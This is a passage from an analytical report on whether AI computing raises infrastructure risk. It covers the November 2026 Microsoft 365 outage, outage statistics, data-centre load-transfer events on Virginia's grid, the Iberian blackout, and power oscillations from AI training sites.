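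The fault was in gateway servers, which receive users' connections and pass them on. According to the final report from Microsoft (2026), a Windows defect that existed only in Exchange Online's configuration made these servers stop responding under heavy load. It took three conditions together to expose the defect:

- Planned maintenance had reduced the available capacity.
- Traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, had moved to the Exchange gateways.
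- North American traffic was at its daily peak.

Microsoft considers this combination normal, and without the defect the servers would have coped. EconoTimes' *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (2026) reports, from Microsoft's preliminary review, that the defect arrived in a July update and that nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was unavailable. That loss by itself puts about 16% more load on the rest. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding.

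The physicists' overload model fits this outage well. Software automatically redistributed traffic when servers failed, but the servers that received it had the same defect. With 80% of them gone, each remaining server would face five times its usual share of any traffic that kept coming. If each server had turned away the requests it could not handle, users would have seen some errors and delays. *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (Endicott, 2026) reports that a system meant to contain the failure also did not work. iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* reports that testing missed the danger partly because the newer servers in use were more vulnerable than those in the test labs.

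*Massive Microsoft outage disrupts businesses, government agencies worldwide* (Deutscher, 2026) lists hospitals, schools, public transport agencies and American courts among those affected. Britain's National Pharmacy Association warned that prescriptions might be slower. The outage also disabled features of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, which reads users' mailboxes to answer their questions. Copilot and the hospitals were affected together because they depended on the same email system, regardless of where Copilot's chips were.

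There is not enough evidence to connect the missing 14% with Microsoft's wider shortage of machines. CRN's *Microsoft 365 Nine-Hour-Plus Outage Is Resolved* reports that Microsoft blamed an outage in January 2026 on high load while maintenance had reduced capacity in North America. That outage is a weak precedent, because maintenance reduces capacity with or without AI, and Microsoft says the November load was within normal limits. Establishing the connection would require showing that the gateways had less spare capacity than in earlier years and that AI was the reason. Microsoft has ruled out AI agents as the cause, but that doesn't settle whether AI had reduced the gateways' spare capacity.

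Early explanations of outages deserve caution. Deutscher reports that on 13 November Microsoft attributed the failure to an earlier network capacity upgrade that caused problems after a recent network change. A week later, the final report attributed it to the Windows defect instead.

### Six days in November

Several other large American systems failed in the same week:

| Date | Organisation | Cause given |
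|---|---|---|
| 12–13 November | Microsoft 365 | Windows defect that appeared under load |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Network fault, still under investigation, possibly from a radar site in Texas or a radio site in Arkansas |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Software bug in hardware on its own premises |
| 17 November | Apple | Faulty internal update |

The FAA's fault destabilised 17 of its 22 en-route control centres and led it to stop flights nationwide for about four hours. Workday, which sells payroll and personnel software, and the National Security Agency (NSA) also had problems. Many people suspected a common cause, but Secretary of State Marco Rubio told reporters that the government had "zero evidence" of a connection, according to Waldvogel (2026), in *What we know about why everything seems to be breaking at once*.

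Such a week can happen by chance more easily than it seems. The complaint tracker Downdetector defines a large outage as more than 50,000 US reports about one company in a day. Gioino (2026) reports in *'The whole internet screams at once'* that Downdetector records slightly more than one a week on average and counted four in this one. If large outages occurred independently at 1.1 a week, about one week in 39 would have four or more, so most years would have at least one such week.

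The same calculation suggests that outages are not perfectly independent. If they were, a week with more than four would occur only about once in three and a half years, but two other weeks in the past year had more than four. One was Christmas week, when many services are probably under the same seasonal strain. The definition also counts outages by company, so a single cloud failure that takes down five famous apps could count as five outages.

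Downdetector logged 6.4 million American reports in the week, four times the usual number. Microsoft accounted for almost 3.9 million of them, so most of the apparent wave was one very large outage. The remaining 2.5 million or so were roughly one and a half times a normal week's total.

Investigators can start with timing to tell a shared cause from a coincidence. In October 2025, systems that used DynamoDB in Virginia failed at the same moment and improved as Amazon made its repairs. In November 2026, the failures began on different days and ended separately. Investigators can then look for a common part, such as a supplier, a network or a software update. Chase's fault was in its own equipment, so it can't have come from a cloud provider. It did spread between banks, though, since Wells Fargo customers also had trouble getting to their money. The rest of the cluster was mostly coincidence.

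Senator Mark Warner blamed organisations' rush to patch software flaws, which AI tools now find faster than companies can fix them. Timing is a poor test for this kind of shared cause, because hurried patches could raise everyone's failure rate without making systems fail on the same day. One official account fits Warner's explanation. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the NSA attributed its trouble to planned maintenance, and that the director of national intelligence linked it to the patching of flaws found by AI. Microsoft's defect, however, dates from July, well before the wave of disclosed flaws that security specialists call "Black October". Apple has not described its faulty update.

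A proper test would compare how many outages now follow security patches within a few days with how many did in the months before AI tools began finding so many flaws. Gioino reports that large outages in Downdetector's American and British data have become rarer since about 2022, apart from the pandemic years. That is evidence against a steady deterioration, but it is weak evidence about a change that started this autumn. Even if Warner is right, the danger would come from what AI can do to software, and it would exist even if AI and banks shared no infrastructure.

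### How often outages happen

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, has published one of the few official counts. FCA's *Information on third-party and cloud service incidents* (2026), a reply to a freedom of information request, covers 2021 to July 2026:

| Incidents reported to the FCA | Number | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| All operational incidents | 5,313 | 100% |
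| Involving the failure of a third party | 1,421 | 27% |
| Third-party incidents from a cyber-attack | 391 | 7% |
| Third-party incidents involving a cloud provider | 64 | 1% |

Cloud providers therefore account for about one report a month. That may understate the problem, because every firm's report counts equally, whatever its severity. A Lloyds outage that affects millions of people counts the same as an afternoon's outage at a small broker. A firm may also name its immediate supplier when the fault was in the cloud that the supplier rents, so 64 is probably too low. One cloud failure can also produce many reports, so it is hard to work out the number of outages from the number of reports. The FCA does not record whether an incident involved an AI service, so nobody can use its data to measure how often AI services and banks fail together.

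The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres and advises their operators, surveys operators about their most recent outage and tracks outages in the news. Its *Annual outage analysis 2026* (2026) finds that outages per site have fallen for a fifth year, although more slowly than before. The total number of outages is still rising because there are more data centres, according to the institute's *Improving outage trends mask growing risks* (2026). This helps reconcile the falling rate with DCD's *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024*, which reports data from an incident register. Because the industry is growing fast, the doubled count does not show that each data centre has become twice as dangerous.

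Power is still the leading cause of major outages in Uptime's data. IT and network problems caused 23% of them in 2024, which Uptime attributes to growing complexity and an increase in faulty changes and configurations, according to *云服务中断成因正在发生变化，从电力故障转向配置和运营管理* (CBINEWS, 2026), a Chinese article on the previous edition of Uptime's report. *Fewer outages reported in 2026* (Robb, 2026) reports that the 2026 edition also found that failures of outside infrastructure have become more prominent. In that edition, 57% of major outages cost more than $100,000, up from 54% in an earlier one. Inflation or slightly different respondents could explain the rise.

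Uptime's ranking of outage causes depends on whom it asks. Data centre operators know when their power fails, but a bug in a cloud provider's login system would not appear as an outage of the building. For a bank that rents all its computing from Amazon, software could be a larger share of the risk than Uptime's figures suggest.

### Physical and software outages compared

The outages that have the best public accounts compare as follows:

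| Outage | Main fault | How far it reached | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, London, July 2022 | Cooling | One zone | Almost 39 hours |
| South Korean government, September 2025 | Fire | 647 systems in one building | Weeks |
| Google, Netherlands, July 2026 | Cooling and power | A few dozen customers | Almost 15 hours |
| Google, London, October 2026 | Power | One zone, with effects across the region | About 6 hours for most machines |
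| Amazon, October 2025 | Software | One region, with some effects worldwide | 14.5 hours |
| Microsoft Azure, October 2025 | Software | Worldwide | About 8 hours |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | Software | 74 countries | Almost 24 hours |

Physical faults probably cause the most outages, since power is the top cause on Uptime's list, but the evidence comes mostly from people who run buildings. The categories also overlap. Uptime would presumably record London's 2026 outage as a power failure, although the generators stayed off because of a badly written control program.

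The difference in breadth is much clearer. The physical faults each started in one building, and only the London power failure had serious effects across a region, while the software faults spread wherever the software ran. The table includes only cases that made the news, so it leaves out the many software faults that providers caught after a few minutes, but it shows how far such faults can spread.

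Outages from software faults and physical damage differed little in length, except in the most extreme cases. Engineers can reverse a bad configuration, then spend most of the outage clearing queues and restarting dependent systems. They can't undo fire damage this way, and only physical damage kept services down for weeks or permanently destroyed data.

Moving AI training to remote campuses would not have prevented any of the three software outages. A bank could have protected itself from Amazon's fault by keeping a working copy of its systems at another provider, as Monzo does. A second provider gives less protection against a physical fault outside the data centre, because Amazon's and Microsoft's buildings in northern Virginia can draw power from the same grid.

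## Grid records: data centres that disconnect all at once

Amazon's and Microsoft's data centres in northern Virginia share a transmission network with the homes, shops and hospitals around them. Three times between July 2024 and July 2026, a fault on that network led many data centres to disconnect almost simultaneously. They switched to their own batteries and generators, as their owners intended, and neither the utility nor the grid operator reported that any of them lost its servers. But the disconnections suddenly left the grid with up to 3,800 megawatts more electricity than its customers were using.

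Grid engineers call this a load transfer event. A draft NERC white paper uses the term "customer-initiated load reduction", according to Henry. The NERC term is more exact because the utility's equipment doesn't disconnect anyone in these events.

### From a short circuit to a surplus

A load transfer event can develop in six steps:

1. A power line develops a short circuit. Until the circuit breakers at its ends open, current pours into the fault and the voltage falls across the surrounding area.
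2. The breakers open within a few hundredths of a second. This isolates the line, and the voltage recovers.
3. The breakers automatically close again, in case lightning or a falling branch caused the fault and it has already cleared. If the line is really broken, the short circuit returns, the voltage dips again and the breakers reopen. This can happen several times.
4. Inside the data centres, UPS systems take over at each dip. Some return the servers to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. Others count the dips and, after too many, keep the site on backup power.
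5. Power stations are still generating for customers who have gone. The surplus makes their generators spin faster, which pushes the grid's frequency above its normal 60 hertz.
6. The voltage rises as well, and if it rises far enough, more data centres switch to backup.

Utilities and data centre designers work to different time limits. *Large Loads and Their Impact on the Grid* (Meier, 2025), a presentation by an engineer at the Texas grid operator, gives 50 to 100 milliseconds (three to six cycles of the alternating current) as the normal time to clear a fault. The computer industry's tolerance curve lets equipment drop out after only 20 milliseconds below 70% of normal voltage. A UPS near the fault therefore has to take over even if the utility's breakers clear the fault on time. How long the site stays off the grid depends on the type of UPS and its settings.

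NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, the official account of the July 2024 event, describes three patterns of disconnection. An ordinary battery UPS returns the load to the grid once the voltage recovers, so the grid loses it only briefly. A diesel rotary UPS uses a flywheel to keep power flowing while a clutch connects a diesel engine, and staff usually have to return the load to the grid by hand. The third pattern comes from a control scheme that can be added to a battery UPS. After a set number of voltage dips, typically three within one minute, it moves the site to backup power until someone reconnects it manually.

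The voltage rises because of reactive power, which an alternating-current grid carries alongside the power that does useful work. Reactive power sustains the magnetic fields in lines, transformers and motors. Heavily loaded lines consume a lot of it, which pulls the voltage down, so utilities connect capacitor banks to supply more. When a large load disappears, the lines consume much less, but the capacitors are still connected, so the voltage climbs. Operators can lower it by disconnecting capacitors or by connecting shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power. Nearby generators can absorb some too.

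Frequency is almost the same everywhere on a connected grid, so thousands of generators help correct it. Voltage varies from place to place, and the data centres' neighbours are the most exposed to changes in it.

### Three events in Virginia

PJM, which runs the grid for 67 million people between Washington and Chicago, describes the July 2026 event as the largest of its kind it has experienced. The table combines figures from PJM, NERC and Dominion, the local utility.

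| | Demand lost | Highest frequency | Highest voltage | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 July 2024 | About 1,500 MW | 60.047 Hz | 107% of normal | Frequency in about 4 minutes, most of the load only after hours |
| 17 February 2025 | About 1,500 MW | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| 22 July 2026 | About 3,800 MW | 60.092 Hz | High, but no peak figure given | Power balance within 9 minutes, load within 30 minutes |

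The February 2025 event is poorly documented. In the Dominion abstract *Utility Perspective of Large Digital Loads*, Rice mentions recent load transfers whose voltage spikes needed manual correction, but doesn't identify the events. The table also leaves out events elsewhere. In the commentary *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (POWER Magazine, 2026), Shalin Savalia, who designs data centre power systems at AWS, writes that NERC counted two losses of more than a gigawatt of data centre load in 2025, and many of more than 100 megawatts.

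In both of the well-documented Virginia events, the utility's protection worked as designed. Breakers cleared every fault in the 2024 event within 66 milliseconds. In 2026 they took two to three cycles, or 33 to 50 milliseconds, with no misfired relays or stuck breakers, according to Wharton.

### Why most of the 2024 load left on the third dip

At about 7 pm on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, a device that diverts surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line. The breakers at each end of the line were set to try three times to restore it, alternating after the first attempt. Because the fault was permanent, every attempt caused another dip, with the voltage falling to between 25% and 40% of normal each time.

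Dominion's log of breaker operations from July 2026 shows almost the same schedule:

| Dip | Cause | Seconds after first dip, 2024 | Seconds after first dip, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original fault | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Both ends reclose at once | 0.5 | Within about a second |
| 3 | One end tries again | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | The other end tries again | 21 | 21 |
| 5 | One end makes its last try | 76 | 76 |
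| 6 | The other end makes its last try | 82 | 81 |

In 2024, about 1,260 of the 1,500 megawatts of lost data centre load disconnected at the third voltage dip and did not reconnect for hours. NERC investigators learned from the data centre owners that sites switched to backup power after counting three dips in a minute. Sites using this rule reached the limit 16 seconds after the original fault, so they all switched together. Bauer, a NERC engineer, calls the rule "3 strikes" and reports that the sites were spread over 25 to 30 substations.

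The six voltage dips lasted 341 milliseconds in total, spread over 82 seconds, but they removed demand equal to a large power station's output from the grid for hours. A site set to count three dips in 15 seconds instead of a minute would never have reached its limit, because the dips were too far apart.

The counting rule is sensible for a single building, because repeated dips can be the first sign of a worse failure, and each time the battery takes over, it uses some of a charge that lasts only minutes. A site that moves to its generators early protects its customers and loses little. The rule causes trouble only when dozens of neighbouring sites use it and the utility's breakers happen to produce three dips within a minute.

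Two accidents on the network of AEP, another large American utility, give more direct evidence that settings decide the outcome. Meier describes a crane that struck a power line in February 2025 and an oversized train that knocked other wires into a transmission line the following month. Several data centres with different owners were close enough to be affected. Some stayed connected, as did some cryptocurrency mines, while data centres drawing 68 and 80 megawatts disconnected after the breakers tried to restore the line. The sites' distances from the fault may explain part of the difference.

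Industrial sites can disconnect too, as some did near Odessa in 2022. *ERCOT Large Electronic Load Ride-Through Requirements (Proposed)* (Gravois, 2026) lists three Texas events that each involved a single industrial site running motors through electronic speed controls.

### Two waves in July 2026

The line that failed on 22 July 2026 carried each phase of its current on a pair of cables. At 7:56 am, one cable pulled out of the metal sleeve that held it. In slides it presented with Wharton, Dominion gave a preliminary finding that the sleeve had overheated because workers had not correctly tightened the bolts on a nearby connection. Dominion inspected the line's other bolts and found nothing wrong.

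Data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts disconnected first. According to PJM, this raised the voltage, which led data centres drawing another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. If PJM is right, the first wave was a common-cause failure, because one series of voltage dips affected every site, and the second was a cascade, because the first wave triggered it.

The order of events fits PJM's explanation but also allows another. Dominion logged the first wave at 07:56:33 and the second at 07:57:40. The breakers made their last two attempts to restore the line at 07:57:25 and 07:57:30. Some of the 1,099 megawatts could have disconnected because of the voltage dips from those attempts, not because of high voltage. Each site's UPS logs could resolve this, since they can record whether low or high voltage triggered a transfer. Dominion planned to complete a formal root-cause analysis in September 2026,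 but no final report appears to be public.

The two waves add up to 4,069 megawatts, more than the event's official size. Dominion's estimate of 3,869 megawatts is the drop in its zone's demand from 17,448 megawatts at 07:56 to 13,579 at 07:57. PJM measured a fall of 3,779 megawatts over its whole territory. These are net figures, so they subtract any load that returned or increased between the two readings. The most likely explanation is that some sites from the first wave had already returned to the grid when the second wave disconnected, as battery UPS systems normally do. Demand elsewhere was probably also rising, since it was almost eight on a summer morning.

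Neither company has explained the difference of 200 to 300 megawatts, and their timestamps don't quite match. PJM recorded its lowest demand at 07:56:45, almost a minute before Dominion logged the second wave. The difference is therefore best treated as uncertainty about the size of the event, which was roughly 3,800 to 4,100 megawatts.

Dominion also reports that one data centre fed current back into the broken line during three of the attempts. Breakers at the two ends of a line can't fully isolate a fault if a customer's equipment is also feeding current into it. Dominion does not say what equipment did this or whether it caused any damage.

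### How the grid absorbed the surplus

Before the 2026 event, PJM's generation was about 246 megawatts short of what it needed. A minute later it had a surplus of 3,928 megawatts. Much of the surplus flowed to neighbouring grids, and PJM's net exports rose from 2,119 to 5,304 megawatts in 30 seconds. PJM is part of a connected grid that covers most of eastern North America, so distant generators helped correct the imbalance. This is the main reason losing 3,800 megawatts of demand raised the frequency by less than a tenth of a hertz.

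PJM's operators then told power stations to produce less and brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes, less than the 30 that NERC's rules allow. One generator near the data centres absorbed 266 megavars of reactive power, while one farther away absorbed 150. Some capacitor banks disconnected automatically because the voltage was high. Operators took other steps by hand, and Dominion connected the last shunt reactor in its log almost three and a half minutes after the first wave disconnected.

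PJM reports no significant effect on reliability. NERC concluded that neither the frequency nor the voltage reached a dangerous level in 2024, although operators had to disconnect capacitors. *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026) describes rules PJM proposed in September 2026 that would require data centres to keep running normally up to 61.2 hertz. The 2026 peak used less than a tenth of the margin between the normal 60 hertz and that limit.

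Ting Labs customers in northern Virginia noticed the 2026 event, reporting flickering lights and noises from air conditioners and refrigerators, according to *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* (McLaughlin, 2026). The company has 1.4 million electrical sensors in homes and other buildings, which picked up voltage disturbances as far away as Chicago. Its chief executive, Bob Marshall, said the grid took about ten minutes to stabilise fully.

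The growth in the size of these events is more worrying than any one of them. Between 2024 and 2026, Dominion's summer peak rose by about 9%, while the largest load transfer grew by roughly 150%. Three events are too few to establish a trend, and the 2026 fault affected both of northern Virginia's large data centre clusters, so its location may explain part of the jump. But even the 2024 loss was far bigger than any single customer's load, so the sites did not disconnect independently.

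Savalia, an AWS engineer writing in a personal capacity, blames the industry's practice of copying one reference design from campus to campus, which leaves thousands of devices with nearly identical settings. He argues that no setting was wrong by itself, but that nobody coordinated two protection systems, the utilities' breaker schedules and the data centres' counting rules. He asks data centres to make most of the changes, including abandoning the counting rule. He wants utilities to publish the reclosing schedules for the lines that feed data centres, so that designers know what their facilities must withstand.

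PJM puts more of the responsibility on the data centres. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs its operating committee, said they were "too sensitive" and were disconnecting too early. Utilities could also make fewer attempts to restore a line or space them further apart, and NERC advises them to consider data centres when they set up automatic reclosing. But automatic reclosing quickly restores lines after temporary faults, so with fewer or later attempts, customers who now see a flicker might instead lose power.

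The authorities have mostly chosen to require changes at the data centres. Dominion now requires new sites to show that they can withstand at least six reclosing attempts, and NERC and PJM each sent proposals to the federal regulator in November 2026 (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). David Souder, who directs PJM's system operations, had already called the present situation "unsustainable" (PJM, 2026).

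### How much of this was AI

The records of these events do not distinguish AI from other computing. NERC established that the 2024 loss was "exclusively data center-type load", and PJM described the 2026 loss in the same way. The UPS settings that triggered the transfers would work the same way in a data centre that only handled email.

Growth in AI could still make these events larger, because the more load there is in one area, the more can disconnect at once. A rough estimate from Epoch AI's records puts AI's share of the 2026 loss at about a fifth. If that is right, about 3,100 megawatts would still have disconnected without those sites, twice as much as in 2024. The estimate of AI's share could easily be wrong by a large factor, but the share would have to be far higher for AI to account for most of the event.

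Extra demand from data centres, for AI or other uses, might also have brought forward the original fault, which bad workmanship had made likely. A loose connection heats up in proportion to the square of the current, so a heavily used line would reach a dangerous temperature sooner. But demand in Dominion's zone that morning was only 69% of its record, and Dominion has not published how heavily the broken line was loaded. Correctly tightened bolts would probably have prevented the failure at any ordinary load.

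The largest AI training sites may behave differently in the future. Microsoft left the UPS and generators for its AI chips out of its Atlanta site, so the chips have no backup supply to transfer to and a severe voltage dip could shut them down. The grid would still lose the load, and changing UPS settings would not prevent it. A simultaneous restart would then matter as much as a simultaneous shutdown.

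Load transfer events are good evidence that data centres can make a grid disturbance larger. In both documented cases, the utility isolated the fault correctly, and the data centres' own equipment then caused the large imbalance. The evidence that AI in particular enlarged these disturbances is much weaker.

### What rising voltage did in Spain and Portugal

On 28 April 2025, a runaway rise in voltage blacked out all of mainland Spain and Portugal. A panel of 49 European experts investigated the blackout for almost a year. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the panel's findings from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, does not include data centres among the causes. The blackout is still relevant because it shows how far a rise in voltage can spread when equipment responds by disconnecting.

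The panel found several weaknesses, none of which would have caused the blackout alone:

- **Little room for error.** Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt network to run at up to 435 kilovolts, close to the level at which generators disconnect to protect themselves. Portugal's limit was 420.
- **Generators that didn't control voltage.** Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. When such a plant produced less, it also absorbed less, and the voltage rose. Some conventional power stations did not absorb as much as the rules required.
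- **Slow reactors.** Staff connected shunt reactors by hand. At 12:32, only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was in use, partly because operators had disconnected some when the voltage was low earlier in the day. They had no time to reconnect the rest.
- **Lightly loaded lines.** Earlier that day, power had been swinging back and forth across the European grid. The French and Spanish operators successfully damped these oscillations, but their measures reduced the load on some lines, which raised the voltage.

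The collapse took less than half a minute. At 12:32:57, generators producing 355 megawatts in Granada disconnected. Another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz 19 seconds later, followed within a second by 928 megawatts across five provinces. The plants that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so each loss raised the voltage further and caused more plants to disconnect. By 12:33:21, Spain had lost its alternating-current links to France and Morocco.

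The panel concluded that Spain and Portugal's automatic defence systems could not stop a blackout caused by overvoltage. As generators disconnected and the frequency fell, these systems cut off customers to restore the balance between supply and demand. But cutting off customers also reduces the load on the lines and removes equipment that absorbs reactive power, which raises the voltage. The data centres' disconnection in Virginia affected the voltage in the same way.

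In Virginia, customers disconnected while the generators stayed connected, so there was too much power, and nearby generators absorbed the extra reactive power as they should. In Spain, by contrast, generators disconnected, so the grid lost both energy supply and its main means of controlling voltage. The three groups of Spanish generators totalled only 2,010 megawatts, about half the 2026 loss in Virginia. How close a grid is to its voltage limit can therefore matter more than the size of the initial loss.

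A load transfer would cause a blackout of this kind only if high voltage disconnected generators or important lines before operators could lower it. In July 2026, Dominion connected its first shunt reactor two and a half minutes after the first wave, whereas the Iberian collapse took 24 seconds. Manual control that slow would not stop a similar cascade, so Virginia depends on generators and automatic equipment responding within seconds, as they did in 2026. Neither PJM nor Dominion has reported how much more reactive power the nearby generators could have absorbed.

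No load transfer is known to have caused a blackout. The Iberian case shows that the dangerous part of the chain can happen, but not that a load transfer would cause a blackout. ENTSO-E (2026) calls the Iberian blackout the first of its kind, so operators have little experience of stopping one, and past events are almost no help in estimating how likely one is.

### Routes to a hospital or a card payment

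A load transfer could harm critical services inside the data centres that leave the grid. A bank whose systems run in one of these buildings depends on batteries and generators from the moment the site transfers, and these do not always work. In Google's London outage of October 2026, the generators never started and the batteries ran out. Suppose, for illustration, that each site's backup has a 1% chance of failing. The 2024 event involved about 60 connection points, which gives a 45% chance that at least one lost power. At the same average size, the 2026 event would have involved about 150, raising the chance to 78%. There is no public report of a site that lost power in either event. A load transfer relies on a whole region's backup systems at once, so as these events grow, it becomes more likely that at least one system will fail.

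Availability zones with separate substations protect a cloud customer if one substation fails. But a short circuit lowers the voltage at many nearby substations, so two zones with entirely separate supplies can still depend on their generators at the same time. In 2024, sites at 25 to 30 substations switched to backup power together. If the generators in two zones also have the same flaw, both zones are much more likely to fail together than the usual calculation predicts.

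Hospitals' own equipment is exposed to the same dips and the high voltage that follows. Most hospitals have generators, but sensitive machines such as scanners may reset during a dip too short for a generator to help. PJM notes that spikes in voltage and frequency can damage grid equipment or cause further disturbances. The accounts of the 2024 and 2026 events mention no effect on hospitals, but grid operators measure megawatts and voltages and would not normally record a scanner restarting.

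The most serious route would be a blackout. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that Spain lost its entire load of 25,638 megawatts and took 16 hours to restore it, while Portugal lost all 5,900 megawatts and took 12 hours. ENTSO-E's investigation covered the grid, and its only description of the wider effects was "major repercussions for citizens and society", but news reports at the time gave more detail. Hospitals kept running on generators and postponed routine operations. Trains stopped, trapping passengers, and mobile phone networks deteriorated as the batteries at their masts ran down. Many shops could accept only cash.

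Payments were more fragile than hospitals because a card payment needs more than a bank's data centre. The shop's terminal needs electricity, and a phone or internet connection has to carry the request to the bank and back. Either can fail while the bank's servers run normally on diesel. Large data centres are among the best-protected buildings in a blackout, so moving AI out of them would help a shop without power only if it made the blackout less likely or shorter.

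Load transfers can also complicate the recovery. In 2026, PJM had told power stations to produce less, and the returning data centres then needed that power again. They came back over 30 minutes, which operators could manage. If all 3,800 megawatts had returned within seconds while generation was still low, the grid would have had a sudden shortage. Ireland has had a smaller version of this problem. Meier reports three faults there that led data centres to switch to their UPS systems, the largest removing 321 megawatts, and says that their reconnection also made the frequency difficult to control. Ireland's grid is far smaller than PJM's, so a much smaller loss has a noticeable effect.

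In 2024, data centres that stayed on backup power for hours gave operators time to restore normal conditions, but they used fuel and staff had to reconnect each site by hand. NERC reports no significant problem when they reconnected. After a full blackout, operators have to restart the grid in small, carefully balanced steps. A data centre that agreed to stay on its generators until told to reconnect would make this easier, while one that reconnected automatically when voltage returned could delay the restart.

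## Measurements and simulations of AI training as a load on the grid

The data centres in the Virginia events disturbed the grid by disconnecting from it. A site that trains a large AI model can also disturb the grid while connected, because its demand can rise and fall every few seconds for weeks. Engineers have measured these swings inside training sites and on the grid, and researchers have simulated what larger swings might do.

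### Why the chips' power moves together

In each iteration of a training run, the chips calculate together and then wait together while they exchange results. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, explains that a GPU draws close to its maximum power while it calculates and can fall almost to idle power while it waits. The drop can come about once a second or every few tens of seconds, depending on the job.

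Suppose 50,000 chips each use one kilowatt more when calculating than when waiting. If they work in step, the site's demand swings by 50 megawatts. If they worked independently, each calculating half the time, demand would typically differ from its average by only about 0.1 megawatts. Ordinary cloud computing is closer to the independent case. Developers could let chips continue without waiting for each other, but Choukse and colleagues report that this can make training less accurate.

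Checkpoints add longer pauses because the chips wait while the system saves its state. The largest changes in power demand come when a job starts, ends or crashes, since thousands of chips then move between idle and full power together. According to NVIDIA, power stations can take between one and 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand.

### What the measurements show

Choukse and colleagues published power readings from a large training job on racks of NVIDIA's H100 servers. Most of the energy in the power swings lay between 0.2 and 3 hertz, or cycles of a third of a second to five seconds. They write that demand within one data centre can oscillate by tens of megawatts in extreme cases.

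Dominion's engineers measured a training site from the grid side. In July 2025 a power line in a part of Virginia with many data centres went out of service, and the load on the line that took over began to swing by 10 to 15 megawatts. The swings repeatedly set off an alarm at 90% of the line's thermal limit. They looked like a sign that the weakened network had become unstable.

*Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior* (Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026) traced the swings to a 100-megawatt data centre whose demand cycled at 0.4 hertz (once every two and a half seconds). The site had behaved this way before the outage, which only moved all the swings onto one line. The outage seemed to have started them because the site's demand happened to steady just before the line went out. A later paper, *When AI Data Center Dynamics Shift* (Mishra, Delaree and colleagues, 2026), identifies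 the site as an AI training load.

The swings had no noticeable effect on the nearest power station, a 700-megawatt plant with four identical units. The swings spread over several lines and transformers at the next large substation, so only a small fraction reached any one generator.

The frequency of the site's load cycles also changed over time. Records from June 2024 onwards show a 0.7-hertz cycle that disappeared for good in early September, a 0.2-hertz cycle that was the most common, and the 0.4-hertz cycle, which first appeared almost a year after the site opened. Each pattern lasted at least several days. Mishra and colleagues explain that operators of AI clusters routinely change how they schedule and divide the work. A utility that tests a site on its opening day may therefore learn little about how it will behave six months later.

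This site swung by 10 to 15% of its rated power, but others may swing by much more. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues, 2026) describes a profile that alternates between 50% and 100% of rated load, and cites reports of swings from 10% to 100%.

### How a small swing becomes a large one

The generators on a grid behave a little like weights joined by springs. After a disturbance, groups of them swing against each other at a natural frequency until the movement dies away. Repeated pushes at the same frequency add energy in every cycle and make the movement grow, which engineers call a forced oscillation. It can make lights flicker, lead protective equipment to disconnect lines or generators, and in the worst case contribute to a blackout.

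Choukse and colleagues list three frequency ranges in which parts of a power system naturally oscillate. Below about 1 hertz, distant regions rock against each other along long transmission lines. Between 1 and 2.5 hertz, neighbouring generators rock against each other. From about 7 hertz to more than 100, the shaft of a single turbine twists back and forth, which can wear out the metal. The power swings of the training job they measured mostly overlap with the two slower ranges.

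For a numerical example, take two equally large areas joined by one line. They rock against each other at 0.625 hertz, and an oscillation left alone loses about a quarter of its size in each cycle (a damping ratio, ζ, of 4.2%). These values come from a standard test grid that Krajacic and colleagues used. A training site in one area swings smoothly between 100 and 150 megawatts. If it did so very slowly, the two areas would share the change equally, and the flow on the line would vary by 25 megawatts. At higher frequencies, this figure is multiplied by

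gain = 1 / √((1 − r²)² + (2ζr)²)

where r is the frequency of the site's swing divided by the natural frequency.

| Frequency of the site's swing | Gain | Swing on the line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 Hz | 1.1 | 28 MW |
| 0.4 Hz | 1.7 | 42 MW |
| 0.5 Hz | 2.7 | 68 MW |
| 0.625 Hz | 12 | 300 MW |
| 0.7 Hz | 3.7 | 92 MW |
| 1.0 Hz | 0.6 | 16 MW |

At the natural frequency, a 50-megawatt swing at the site produces a 300-megawatt swing on the line. The swing on the line would reach 95% of that size after about 18 seconds of steady oscillation. Lengthening each iteration from 1.6 seconds to 2 would cut it to 68 megawatts. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) builds on this idea by treating a job as a signal whose frequency the operator can work out from the iteration length.

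But avoiding one frequency is not enough. Training power jumps between levels, so it looks more like a square wave than the smooth wave in the example. A square wave also contains weaker waves at three, five and seven times its main frequency. If the site jumped between 100 and 150 megawatts at 0.208 hertz, its third harmonic would be a 21-megawatt swing at 0.625 hertz, which alone would make the power on the line swing by about 127 megawatts. Krajacic and colleagues found the same effect in simulations, where swings at about 0.2 and 0.12 hertz set off large oscillations near 0.6 hertz.

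In January 2019, a faulty generating unit in Florida caused a strong forced oscillation in the eastern US grid, with a source of about 200 megawatts. The oscillation grew quickly, levelled off, and stopped only when the unit went out of service. It caused no serious disruption, but Choukse and colleagues warn that large training jobs could produce much larger power swings.

### Ways to flatten the swings

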